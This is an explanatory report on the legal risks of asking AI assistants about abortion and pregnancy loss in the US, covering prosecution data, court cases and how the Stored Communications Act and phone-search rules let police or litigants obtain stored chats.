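# Reproductive health questions to AI assistants when chat logs can be demanded in court

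## Reproductive health questions, stored chats and the law after Dobbs

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about health worries, including contraception, pregnancy loss and abortion. In the United States, where a number of states have made it a crime to provide an abortion since 2022, police, prosecutors and the parties to a lawsuit can sometimes obtain the stored conversations. An AI company's decisions about what to keep, what its assistant should ask and how to respond to legal demands therefore affect users' legal exposure.

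Leah, an invented user, lives in a state that bans abortion at every stage of pregnancy, with narrow exceptions. She has logged in to an assistant with her everyday email address. One evening she asks how late in pregnancy she can travel to another state for an abortion. Then she asks how much bleeding is dangerous after taking the pills for a medication abortion (usually mifepristone followed by misoprostol), and then whether the bleeding could be a miscarriage.

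It is unclear from Leah's three questions whether she has taken pills, is thinking about taking them, or is losing a pregnancy without having taken anything. A doctor would ask her, but someone reading the chat a year later would have to guess, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would probably guess differently.

### What a chat leaves behind

The most obvious trace is the full text of Leah's messages and the assistant's replies. The AI company also holds account records, such as her name, email address, payment details, log-in times and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection). These records tie the text to a person and often to a rough location.

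Many assistants also have a memory, a set of notes drawn from past chats and reused in later ones. A note that Leah is nine weeks pregnant could come up in a conversation about travel insurance a month later, and in some products the note remains after she deletes the original chat. Her phone may also hold the conversation in the open app, screenshots, notification previews and backups. Police who can unlock the phone may be able to read the conversation without contacting the AI company.

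A search engine can also store what Leah types, but a chat reveals much more. A search for a state's abortion limit is a few words long, while in a chat she explains herself, answers follow-up questions and reacts to replies. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, give two reasons why this exposes more. Open-ended, human-like exchanges lead people to disclose more than they planned, and software can infer things they never said, such as a pregnancy from remarks about cycles and symptoms. The researchers interviewed 18 US users, half of them from states with bans, and many were unsure or mistaken about how chatbots store and delete data. The team picked participants for variety, so the interviews show what kinds of misunderstanding exist but not how common each one is.

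HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, binds clinicians, hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle records for them, but it generally does not cover an AI company whose customer types her symptoms into a consumer product. Many states also let a patient stop her doctor from testifying about what she said, with exceptions that vary, but a general-purpose assistant is not a doctor. Medical confidentiality has limits too. HIPAA lets clinicians comply with court orders, and *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025), a count by Pregnancy Justice, a nonprofit that defends pregnant people, traced information to a medical setting in 264 of 412 pregnancy-related prosecutions. Still, a doctor has professional duties to the patient and writes a short note in clinical language, while the AI company may hold a transcript.

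### How many people ask

OpenAI has published the largest figures. In January, it reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that health care accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide, and that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or roughly 200 million people, asked about it each week. By July, the company counted more than 300 million people a week, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

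In a March poll of American adults by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 32% had used a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Most of them wanted quick advice, but trouble affording or reaching care also played a part, particularly for younger adults. In June, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly. The two figures are surprisingly close. Either most people who try this become regular users or use grew a good deal in three months, and the polls can't show which. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports, from a survey of 3,488 adults, that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

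All of these figures cover health in general, so they are an upper limit on the number of people asking what Leah asks. Estimates from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, better indicate how many people face her problem. It estimates that 142,000 people crossed state lines for an abortion in 2025, and that clinicians provided 91,000 abortions by telehealth to people in states with total bans, up from 72,000 in 2024. Each of those people had to find out about gestational limits, pills, or both.

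### Four ways the law reaches a record

A *search warrant* is a judge's order that lets police obtain specified evidence. The judge must first find probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A *subpoena* is a demand for records that usually requires no such finding. Both prosecutors and lawyers in civil suits use subpoenas.

*Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant records from the other, and often from outsiders. It does not require a crime, so a former partner suing over an abortion could seek Leah's messages this way. A *preservation order* is a court's instruction to keep records that someone would otherwise delete. The order does not by itself give anyone access to the records, but it can override the company's normal deletion schedule. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law of 1986,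 largely determines which of these tools can reach the content of a chat and which can reach only the account records.

### What Dobbs changed

In 1973 the US Supreme Court held in *Roe v. Wade* that the Fourteenth Amendment protected a right to abortion. The Court overturned *Roe* on 24 June 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which left states free to ban abortion outright. Perry, Pillay and colleagues note in a lawyers' survey of the bans that some states relied on prohibitions older than *Roe*. The Guttmacher Institute counted the laws in effect in November 2026 as follows.

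| Law in effect | Where |
| --- | --- |
| Ban at all stages, with exceptions | 13 states: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, West Virginia |
| Limit within the first 18 weeks | 7 states: Florida, Georgia, Iowa and South Carolina (6 weeks); Nebraska and North Carolina (12); Utah (18) |
| Later limit | 21 states, mostly at fetal viability or between 20 and 24 weeks |
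| No gestational limit | 9 states and the District of Columbia |

All thirteen total bans have an exception to save the pregnant woman's life. Eight have no exception for rape or incest, and five have none for threats to her health that don't endanger her life.

The answer to Leah's first question depends on where she goes and how each state counts the weeks of pregnancy. Wisconsin's limit is 20 weeks from fertilisation. Clinicians usually count from the last menstrual period, so a clinic's website is likely to give the limit as about 22 weeks.

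State abortion laws are unlikely to change quickly. Voters in Nevada and Virginia added abortion rights to their state constitutions in November 2026, but Democrats did not take full control in any state that bans abortion at six weeks or earlier, according to ABC News' *Democrats supporting abortion rights won in the midterms, but changes unlikely soon* (2026). Enforcement can change faster than the statutes. In Texas, the incoming Democratic attorney general has promised not to sue out-of-state clinicians who mail pills to patients, though his Republican predecessor did. Repeal there remains unlikely because Republicans still hold 19 of the 31 seats in the state Senate, as Rahman (2026) notes in *The States Where Abortion Laws Could Change After the Midterms*. These changes in enforcement matter for stored chats because Leah may type her questions under a prosecutor with no interest in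 them, and the chat may still exist when the next one takes office.

### Whom prosecutors can charge

The bans mainly target people who perform or supply abortions. Felix, Sobel and Salganicoff (2025), in *Criminal Penalties for Physicians in State Abortion Bans*, reviewed the twelve states that had total bans in early 2025 and found criminal penalties for clinicians in eleven. In Alabama the sentence runs from 10 to 99 years. West Virginia's ban carries no prison term for licensed physicians but three to ten years for anyone else who breaks it. At that time no clinician had gone to prison for performing an abortion since Dobbs, though a Louisiana grand jury had indicted a New York doctor who mailed pills for a minor, along with the minor's mother. New York has a shield law, which limits cooperation with other states' investigations of abortion that is lawful in New York, but it did not protect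 the mother, who was in Louisiana.

Leah's chat could therefore interest investigators even if they do not want to charge her. If she names the website that sent the pills or the friend who paid for them, the conversation is evidence about someone else.

Mainstream anti-abortion organisations say Leah herself could not be charged. The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Pro-Life Laws Exempt Women from Prosecution* examined 27 states and concluded that women will not face prosecution for seeking or obtaining an abortion, because the statutes either exempt them expressly or apply only to those who perform it. That is a fair reading of most abortion statutes. Nevada is the exception, with a 1911 law under which a woman can face charges for ending her own pregnancy after 24 weeks. By June 2026, legislators in eight other states had introduced 14 bills to punish the pregnant woman, according to the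 Guttmacher Institute, and none had passed. National Right to Life, one of the largest anti-abortion groups, opposes prosecuting women, as PBS's *States with abortion bans target pills sent by out of state providers* (2026) reported. A smaller "abolitionist" wing of the movement wants them tried for homicide.

The institute's reassurance covers only abortion statutes, which prosecutors rarely use in pregnancy-related cases. Bach, Wasilczuk and Hutchens (2026) found in *What's Dobbs Got to Do with It?* that only one of 412 pregnancy-related prosecutions in the two years after Dobbs relied on a criminal abortion law. The most common charges were child abuse, neglect or endangerment, usually over drug use in pregnancy. Alabama prosecutors, for example, use a law against exposing a child to dangerous chemicals. Other prosecutors bring homicide charges when a pregnancy ends in a death, and thirty-eight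 states have some form of fetal homicide law. A few charge women with mishandling remains, tampering with evidence or failing to report a birth or death.

Most of these methods are older than Dobbs. Bach and colleagues say that, technically, the ruling did not cause the prosecutions, because state law already included the idea of the fetus as a crime victim. In their account, Dobbs did remove the constitutional bar, grounded in privacy, to accusing a woman of a crime against her own pregnancy.

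*Over 900 women charged for criminal conduct during pregnancies* (Resnick, 2026) reports that 902 women faced pregnancy-related charges in the three years after Dobbs, but that the researchers found only 13 allegations about obtaining, seeking or researching an abortion. On those numbers, Leah is very unlikely to be charged over three questions to an assistant. The risk rises if something else goes wrong first, such as a stillbirth at home that brings in the police. In one kind of homicide case that Bach and colleagues describe, the state says a baby was born alive and the defence says the woman had a miscarriage or stillbirth. Both sides in such a case would be interested in Leah's third question, read straight after her second.

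New laws may also weaken the legal distinction between suppliers and patients. In the first half of 2026, Iowa, Mississippi, Oklahoma and South Dakota enacted laws against distributing abortion pills, and Mississippi's covers buying as well as selling them. The Guttmacher Institute warns that such laws may in some cases lead to charges against pregnant women. This is a prediction by an opponent of the laws, and it is not yet clear whether any prosecutor will bring such charges.

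### Why a good answer makes a worse record

Leah's questions need different amounts of personal detail. An assistant can answer the first by listing the limits in nearby states, and she can work out which ones apply to her. To tell her whether she still has time, it needs the date of her last period. Once she types it, the chat contains evidence of her pregnancy, how far along she was, and that she was thinking of leaving the state to end it.

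The second question can also be answered in general terms, by listing the warning signs that should send anyone to emergency care. A more useful reply depends on when she took the pills, how far along she was, how many pads she has soaked in the past hour and whether she has a fever. Heavy bleeding is expected for some hours after misoprostol but might not be at another time. The third question is almost impossible to answer usefully without detail, because whether this looks like a miscarriage depends on whether she took anything, which is also the fact an investigator would most want.

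AI companies have commercial and medical reasons to encourage users to disclose more. OpenAI's health feature, which began reaching US users in July 2026, lets people connect Apple Health and supported medical records so that ChatGPT can use them in its answers. This plainly helps someone trying to understand a cholesterol result. Most of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed accepted the privacy risk in exchange for useful answers, and abortion was the main subject that made them wary.

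Withholding details out of caution can also endanger a user's health. If Leah asks only about heavy bleeding and pain, without mentioning the pregnancy or the pills, the assistant may assume she is having a bad period. It may then fail to mention ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the uterus and can be fatal if untreated.

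## Which records have been used in abortion and pregnancy cases

Nobody publishes a count of how often police use digital records in abortion cases. The nearest substitutes are a tally of pregnancy-related prosecutions, a few cases that reporters followed closely, and a newspaper's review of court cases that cite chatbot conversations. Together they give a rough idea of the risk Leah takes by asking her questions and of which records matter once police are interested in someone.

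### What the prosecution counts include

Pregnancy Justice compiles the main tally with the law professors Wendy Bach and Madalyn Wasilczuk. The team finds cases through outreach, web and media searches, records requests, and people who come to the nonprofit for help. They count a case only if they have the defendant's name, the date and county of the charge, and a charging document that ties the charge to a pregnancy, a loss or a birth. They code what police and prosecutors alleged, which may not be what happened.

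Of the 412 prosecutions in the first two years after Dobbs, 399 included an allegation of substance use in pregnancy, and in 268 it was the only allegation. Nine in ten of the pregnancies with a recorded outcome ended in a live birth. Prosecutors alleged cannabis use in 175 cases and abortion medication in three. So a pregnant woman in Alabama who asks an assistant whether cannabis is safe for morning sickness is asking about something far more common in these cases than anything Leah asks about. An AI company that treated abortion as the only legally sensitive topic in pregnancy would miss questions like hers.

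Nine of the 412 cases included an allegation about abortion, such as possessing abortion pills or trying to obtain an abortion. Pregnancy Justice says it is unclear how prosecutors intend to use that evidence. The group, which opposes these prosecutions, reads the nine cases as a sign that merely contemplating an abortion can count against a defendant charged with something else. Nine cases are too few to establish how often that happens, but the Mississippi case below shows that it can happen.

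The published figures have no category for searches, messages or phones. Their category for medical settings applies to 264 cases and could cover a nurse's report, a drug test or an officer's questions at a bedside. Child-welfare agencies were involved in 217 cases. Castellano (2026), in *Tens of Thousands of Mothers Were Flagged to Police*, counted more than 70,000 referrals to law enforcement over alleged drug use in pregnancy and called that a significant undercount. In a typical case, then, the police start with information from a hospital, and a chat log would add little to a positive drug test.

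Walker (2026) reports in *Prosecutors Filed Over 900 Cases of “Pregnancy-Related Crimes” Since Dobbs* that 876 of the 955 charges in the team's three-year update, from October 2026, were for child abuse, neglect or endangerment. The rise from 412 defendants to 902 may not reflect a surge in the third year. Alabama went from 192 cases to 204, while South Carolina went from fewer than 100 to 381. Prosecutors in South Carolina may have brought many more cases, but the researchers may also have obtained older records that they had not seen before. The counts are better read as a minimum than as a trend, and they leave out everyone charged since mid-2025.

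Of the 13 abortion-related allegations in the three-year data, any about researching an abortion would be closest to Leah's situation. Pregnancy Justice would not give Resnick details of the 13 allegations and hopes to publish a full analysis in 2028. The figures don't yet show whether any involved a search engine, a phone or an assistant.

### Searches in Mississippi, messages in Nebraska

In 2017, Latice Fisher lost a baby at home in Mississippi at about 36 weeks of pregnancy. A call to the emergency services started the investigation. Police later found that she had looked up abortion information online, and she went to jail (Fortune, 2022). The searches that made her case famous came from her own phone, which she had handed to investigators, so no company had to disclose anything. They included a search for buying misoprostol, but prosecutors had no proof that she ever took any. A grand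 jury indicted her for second-degree murder in 2018. The district attorney later dropped the charge, and a second grand jury declined to indict her.

The searches could show at most what Fisher had considered, not what had caused the death. A chat is likely to be more persuasive evidence of what someone had considered, but no better evidence of the cause of death.

In a Nebraska case, Jessica Burgess told her 17-year-old daughter over Facebook Messenger in April 2022 that the abortion pills had arrived, and explained how to take them. The daughter was past the state's 20-week limit then in force. Police in Norfolk began investigating after a tip-off, according to Prospect's *How a private message gets you sent to prison*. The mother and daughter said the pregnancy had ended in a stillbirth, and they were first charged with concealing a death and illegally disposing of remains.

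The autopsy listed the cause of death as undetermined. Its findings were consistent with a stillbirth, but the plastic bag around the remains raised the possibility of asphyxia. A detective then asked a court for a warrant to Facebook, saying police needed the messages to clarify "whether the baby was stillborn or asphyxiated", according to Fortune (August 2022). Facebook turned over messages about buying the pills and burning the remains, which authorities said showed an abortion rather than the miscarriage the two had described, according to WHYY's *Nebraska cops used Facebook messages to investigate an alleged illegal abortion*. Burgess pleaded guilty the following year and was sentenced to two years in prison.

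Several details of the Burgess case bear on an AI company:

- The stated purpose of the warrant was to find out how a baby had died. Someone at a company who screened incoming demands for the word "abortion" could easily have passed it.
- Police served the warrant in mid-June 2022, before the Supreme Court decided Dobbs. The case did not depend on any of the newer bans.
- About seven weeks passed between the messages and the warrant. A company that erased conversations after 30 days would have had nothing left to hand over, unless someone had told it to preserve them.
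- Meta, Facebook's parent company, could read the messages. The Verge's *Meta-provided Facebook chats led a woman to plead guilty to abortion-related charges* notes that they were unencrypted.

The most damaging message was an instruction to take one pill, wait 24 hours and then take the other. Any assistant that answers questions about medication abortion will write similar sentences. Burgess's message was stronger evidence because she was writing to a particular person about pills that had just come in the post. An assistant's explanation proves very little unless the user has added those facts herself.

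### The Durham teenagers

On 29 July 2026 an 18-year-old in Durham, North Carolina, gave birth on a toilet at home after taking abortion pills. She was about 31 weeks pregnant, past the state's 12-week limit, and the baby needed CPR and went to hospital. Police charged the mother with assault with a deadly weapon with intent to kill and two other offences, and charged the 19-year-old father with negligent child abuse.

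This investigation also began with a 911 call. It is unclear who made it, though the father and the young woman's mother were both there when police arrived (Solomon, 2026, *Young NC couple arrested after teen allegedly took abortion pills*). The father told officers that the couple had learned of the pregnancy in June, at about 20 weeks, and that the pills were in her purse, which police never found. According to the search warrants, she ordered mifepristone online from Virginia. Solomon mentions no phone search or demand for records from a company. The police seem to have built most of the case from what people told them at the scene.

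By late October the district attorney, Satana Deberry, had dropped all the charges. The court papers give no reason, according to *Charges Dropped Against Woman Who Left Her Premature Baby in the Toilet* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site. Deberry had pledged in 2022 not to spend her office's resources on criminalising personal medical decisions (Blythe, 2026, *Body of Evidence*). The NC Values Coalition, a conservative group, called dropping the charges a failure of accountability towards a vulnerable child. A district attorney in another county might well have pursued the case.

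If the case had continued, a chat log could have been important evidence for either side. The reported dates don't quite fit, since someone at 20 weeks on June 1 would have been at 28 or 29 weeks by the end of July, not 31. The young woman's beliefs about her dates are relevant to a charge of intending to kill. Her lawyer would want a conversation in which an assistant gave her a wrong answer about how far along she was, while the prosecutor would want one in which she typed the right date and asked about pills anyway.

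Each of these cases began with something that happened offline, such as a death, a tip-off about remains, or a premature birth, and nobody looked for records until afterward. A Texas case from 2022 also began offline, when a hospital reported a woman. Police arrested her for murder over what they called a self-induced abortion, and the district attorney moved to dismiss the charge because it was not a criminal matter under Texas law, according to MPR News' *Murder charge in Texas over an alleged self-induced abortion dropped* (2022). None of these cases began with police searching a company's records for people who had asked about abortion, but they are cases that made the news and may not be typical.

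The charges also often failed. Besides the Mississippi, Durham and Texas cases, a Kentucky prosecutor dropped a fetal homicide charge in January 2026 against a woman whom police accused of taking abortion medicine and burying the remains. The state's fetal homicide law did not allow the charge (Ladd, 2026, *Kentucky prosecutor drops fetal homicide charge in abortion case*). The women still went through arrest and publicity, and some spent time in jail.

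### Chatbot conversations in court

A Washington Post review of public records and local news stories found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, August 2026). The cases in the article involve vandalism, stalking, fraud, a dispute over a noncompete agreement and a teenager's claim that social media had harmed him. None is about abortion or pregnancy loss.

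Two searches on 6 December 2026, one of the web and one of the news, also found no abortion or pregnancy-loss case that used an AI assistant's logs. The searches were brief, and police and litigants don't have to present in court everything they obtain. If chatbot logs have surfaced in about a dozen known cases of every kind, and abortion allegations in 13 prosecutions in three years, few cases would involve both even if detectives treated chats exactly like text messages. The lack of known cases is therefore poor evidence that police would leave such chats alone.

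For an AI company, the more useful finding is that in many of the 12 cases, police or an opposing party found the logs on the user's own device, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Often the user had agreed to the search. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent when officers ask to look through a phone. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars consented, and police found that he had described the damage to ChatGPT and asked whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty.

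In such cases, an officer who opens the app can read any conversation still in it, whatever the AI company's policy on warrants. Whether a conversation is still there depends on how long the app keeps its visible history and how easily the user can clear it.

OpenAI gave government agencies data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but a tiny share of its hundreds of millions of users. The company has also reported some users to the police on its own initiative, including the Florida man in the stalking case, after its software and human reviewers flagged threats of violence. OpenAI says it does this when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In a state whose law treats a fetus as a person, someone might argue that a plan to take abortion pills meets that description. Nothing in the Post's review suggests that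 OpenAI interprets its rule this way, but a company could remove the doubt by saying that its rule does not cover such plans.

Two of the cases, including that of the Missouri student who asked about getting caught, show how worry can become evidence. In the other, a Michigan tyre salesman whose former employer was suing him asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The employer obtained the conversation after the salesman's lawyer volunteered a search of his devices, and the judge treated the salesman's conduct as compelling evidence that he had deliberately held back information. Leah might ask an assistant whether the police can see what she has typed, or how to delete it. That is a reasonable question from a frightened person, but a prosecutor could present it as a sign of a guilty conscience.

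The teenager in the social media case had brought the lawsuit himself, and the defendants' lawyers used his ChatGPT history against him. If a woman sued a hospital for mishandling her miscarriage, the hospital's lawyers could likewise ask for everything she told an AI assistant the week she miscarried and use it against her.

### Civil suits in Texas

Texas House Bill 7, in force since December 2025, forbids providing abortion-inducing drugs to or from anyone in the state. Almost anyone can sue a violator for at least $100,000. A plaintiff with no connection to the case keeps $10,000, and the rest goes to a charity they choose (Draeger-Mazer, 2026, *Texas woman sues anti-abortion group for ordering abortion pill*).

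The law exempts a pregnant woman for what she does to have an abortion, so nobody could use it to sue Leah. A plaintiff could sue the prescribing clinician and perhaps the friend who drove the pills across town, since the law also covers transporting the drugs within Texas. A chat in which Leah names either of them would help the plaintiff. The award gives strangers a financial reason to look for such evidence, but they would first have to learn about the abortion. A relative or former partner is more likely to know about it and to have seen her phone.

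One of the suits so far comes from the other side of the abortion debate. In October 2026 a mother of two, using a pseudonym, sued four members of Students for Life of America, an anti-abortion group that had lobbied for the law. She alleges that they ordered abortion pills on their phones outside the Space Center Houston in March. She is seeking the cost of raising her two children, saying the state's laws prevented her from aborting them. Her evidence includes a social media post, since expired, in which one of the four announced that they were ordering pills undercover. It is doubtful that ordering alone breaks the law, and the complaint does not say exactly how the four placed the orders.

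The case is partly a demonstration, but it shows how a civil suit can proceed. The plaintiff began with one public post, and her lawyer, Molly Duane, hopes the suit will reveal what the defendants did with the pills. Discovery can reveal such facts in any civil case, so an anti-abortion plaintiff who began with a single screenshot of Leah's chat could use it the same way against the person who supplied Leah.

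### Searches and phones in Britain

In England and Wales, an 1861 statute made it a crime for a woman to end her own pregnancy, and the Abortion Act of 1967 created exceptions without repealing it. A woman's searches could therefore be direct evidence against her. In 2023 a court jailed a woman who had taken abortion pills when she was between 32 and 34 weeks pregnant. She had obtained them by post during the pandemic. The investigation began after she called for an ambulance, and the prosecution relied on her internet searches, including one about how to have an abortion without seeing a doctor. The Court of Appeal suspended her sentence a month later.

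Guidance from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, which drew protests in 2025, advised officers investigating a suspicious pregnancy loss to consider the woman's phone, including her searches, messages and health apps. An AI assistant's chat history would fit on that list. In June 2025 the House of Commons voted by 379 to 137 to stop treating women who end their own pregnancies as criminals, while keeping the offences for people who help them outside the legal rules. That change would bring the law closer to most American bans, under which a woman's records are mainly useful as evidence against other people.

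### Setting the charges against the number of abortions

KFF's *Abortion Trends Before and After Dobbs* (2026) gives national totals of 1.05 million abortions in 2023, 1.11 million in 2024 and 1.13 million in 2025. That implies about 3.2 million in the three years that Pregnancy Justice covers, or about one abortion-related allegation per 250,000 abortions, given the 13 allegations. That ratio is reassuring, but other denominators give higher rates.

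| Cases | Compared with | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 with an abortion-related allegation, June 2022 to June 2025 | about 3.2 million abortions nationwide in the same period | 1 in 250,000 |
| The same 13 | about 117,500 telehealth abortions in states with total bans, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 31 involving a fetal or infant death, June 2022 to June 2024 | about 42,000 stillbirths nationwide in the same period | 1 in 1,400 |

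The first ratio doesn't fit Leah's situation, because most of those 3.2 million abortions took place where abortion is legal. The second uses the Guttmacher Institute's estimates for people in states like hers. It probably overstates her risk, because it compares three years of cases with 18 months of abortions and leaves out everyone who travelled or got pills some other way. The third is even rougher, because it relies on the usual estimate of 21,000 stillbirths a year and some of the 31 deaths came after birth. It still suggests that the danger comes mostly from a late loss that somebody reports, and much less from the abortion itself.

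None of these figures gives a particular person's risk. The 13 women may not all have had abortions, since the allegations include seeking or researching one. The tally leaves out cases the researchers couldn't find and investigations that ended without a charge, even if police searched a woman's phone. The risk is also very uneven. Three states account for 807 of the 902 women in the latest count, and more than three-quarters of the defendants in the two-year count had low incomes.

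The ratios are good enough to show that someone whose chance of being charged is one in several thousand would be worse off with a vaguer answer about dangerous bleeding, meant to leave less in the record. They are a weaker argument for keeping the chat afterwards, because the company can delete it once the assistant has answered.

They also assume that prosecutors will keep behaving as they have. Bills to punish women who have abortions, which the abolitionists support, would change that if any passed. Eric Scheidler, who runs the Pro-Life Action League, opposes the idea partly because, he told Resnick, "every miscarriage would have to be investigated". T. Russell Hunter, an abolitionist leader in Oklahoma, accepts that some women who miscarry would face investigation and blames this on people who break the law. Under such a law, police would have a reason to request Leah's third question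 even if nobody had reported anything suspicious.

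## How police and litigants can get a stored chat

A detective who wanted Leah's three questions could search her phone or ask the AI company for its copy. A lawyer in a civil suit could ask Leah for them. The rules for the company's copy are the least settled, because Congress wrote them in 1986 for email and rented computer time, and judges are only now deciding whether they cover chats with an AI assistant.

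### Searching the phone

The US Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one taken from someone under arrest. To get a warrant, an officer must swear to facts that establish probable cause and describe what the search is for. Phone warrants are still often broad, because officers argue that they can't know which app holds the evidence. A warrant for messages about a pregnancy would probably cover chats with an AI assistant too.

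If Leah consents to a search, the police need no warrant. Her consent must be voluntary, but officers don't have to tell her that she may refuse. She can limit her consent, for example to her text messages, or withdraw it later, though an officer may have read the chat by then. Someone who shares her device, such as her husband, can sometimes consent in her place.

Courts disagree about whether police can make someone unlock a phone. The highest courts of Pennsylvania, Indiana and Utah have sided with people who refused to give a passcode, reasoning that giving it would reveal the contents of their minds. The highest courts of Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois have ruled that people can be compelled to unlock a phone in some cases. Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether police can make someone unlock a phone with a fingerprint.

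Unlike a photo album, an assistant app also keeps much of its history on the company's servers and shows it only when connected. In *Riley* the government conceded that its power to search a person on arrest did not extend to files stored remotely. Whether a warrant covers those files depends on its wording. Officers often disconnect a seized phone from its network, partly to stop anyone erasing it remotely, and then they may see only what the app has already downloaded.

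None of these limits applies to a private person. A former partner who picks up Leah's phone and photographs the screen may be breaking another law, but police can usually use what he brings them if they didn't ask him to get it.

### Asking the user in a lawsuit

In discovery, litigants can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to what is at stake. Leah may have to produce her chat history even though the company stores it, because she can log in and copy it. The Stored Communications Act doesn't protect her here, because it restricts the company, not her.

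Texas House Bill 7 exempts the pregnant woman from suit, but a plaintiff suing the clinician who prescribed Leah's pills could subpoena her as a witness, for both her documents and her testimony. She could ask the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, or to keep her name out of the public file. She could also refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate her. That right gives weaker protection to what she has already written, because nobody forced her to write it. She could be penalized for deleting the chat after receiving the subpoena.

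### What the Stored Communications Act allows

Section 2702 of the Act governs what an online service may disclose voluntarily, and section 2703 governs what the government can compel. Under section 2702, a service open to the public may not knowingly disclose the content of its customers' communications to anyone unless an exception applies. One exception is the customer's consent, and another is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person. Because the Act is federal, a state law that treats a fetus as a person doesn't determine who counts as a person there. A service may also give police content that it came across inadvertently and that appears to relate to a crime, though a company whose reviewers deliberately read flagged chats would struggle to argue that it found them inadvertently.

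Services covered by section 2702 generally may not disclose content, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains, and there is no exception for a subpoena in a civil suit. So if the Act covers an assistant, someone suing Leah's friend can't get the chat from the AI company and has to get it from Leah. But the section lets a company give account records to anyone outside government, so a civil subpoena can compel those.

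| Tool | What the requester needs | What it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil subpoena | Relevance to a lawsuit | Account records, but no content |
| Government subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, usually without a judge | Name, address, log-in times, IP addresses and payment details |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Those details and the remaining account records |
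| Search warrant | Probable cause, found by a judge | Everything, including content |
| Preservation request under section 2703(f) | A government request, with no judge and no set level of suspicion | Nothing yet, but the company must keep a copy for 90 days, renewable for another 90 |

The table gives current practice for content, which is stricter than the text of the Act. The Act always requires a warrant for messages that an email service has held for 180 days or less, but police can demand older messages, and files in remote storage, with a subpoena or a court order if they notify the customer. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, requires a warrant for the content of email. The decision binds federal courts in only four states, including Kentucky and Tennessee, which ban abortion. Large technology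 companies responded to the decision by insisting on warrants everywhere.

A subpoena can harm a user even if it doesn't require an AI company to hand over the content of any chats. Suppose police find a printed chat about misoprostol in a house where three women live. The company's log-in times and IP addresses could show which of them was using the service on the evening of the chat.

The preservation request has drawn the most criticism from civil liberties groups. In a case about email, Dincer and Mulvey (2019) objected in *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* that police can have a person's messages copied and held for up to half a year without asking a judge or meeting any standard of suspicion. The request covers what the company holds on the day it arrives. If Leah deletes her chat the next morning, the company still has the preserved copy, and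 usually nobody tells her. Lee (2026) writes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that Canadian police can make a similar demand without a judge, but they need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence.

### Whether the Act covers talk with a machine

The Act protects the contents of an "electronic communication", which it defines as roughly any transfer of writing, images or data over a network. The definition doesn't require a second person. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that courts have readily applied it to traffic between browsers and websites for more than 20 years, and that search queries have qualified as content. In her view, Leah's messages and the assistant's replies both count. Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance law specialists she cites, reach the same conclusion from the Act's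 legislative history.

It is harder to say how the Act classifies an AI assistant. The Act covers *electronic communication services*, which let people send and receive messages, and *remote computing services*, which store or process data for the public. An assistant processes what Leah types and stores the result, so it appears to be a remote computing service. But section 2702 stops a remote computing service from disclosing content only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for anything else. Many AI companies reserve the right to train models on their customers' chats.

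A California appeal court relied on that condition in July 2024, in a case where a man accused of murder wanted the victim's social media messages for his defence. The court concluded that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act's ban because their terms let them use customers' content for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, said the ruling upset decades of shared understanding. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supporting the companies, argued that the Act applies even where a company can access messages for legitimate business purposes (*Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County*, 2025).

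If the appeal court's reasoning prevails, whether a stranger can subpoena Leah's chat could depend on the AI company's training policy. A company that used the chat only to answer her would have the strongest claim to the Act's protection.

Another argument against coverage is that a message to an assistant arguably stops at the AI company, while an email passes through Google on its way to somebody else. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, so a company that counted as the recipient could hand over the chat without asking Leah. In 2005 a federal court held that the airline JetBlue, whose customers had typed their details into its booking site, was neither kind of service the Act covers. An assistant is closer to rented computing than a booking form is, because customers use it to process their words. I think that makes Pfefferkorn's reading the better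 one, but a judge could reasonably disagree.

The federal government has so far behaved as if the Act applies. An agent who sought a warrant to OpenAI in 2025 cited section 2703, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the citation from an old template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant. OpenAI's policy is to give American police content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer. The company asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", so a customer can't tell whether it would hand over her chat in response to a subpoena.

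### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

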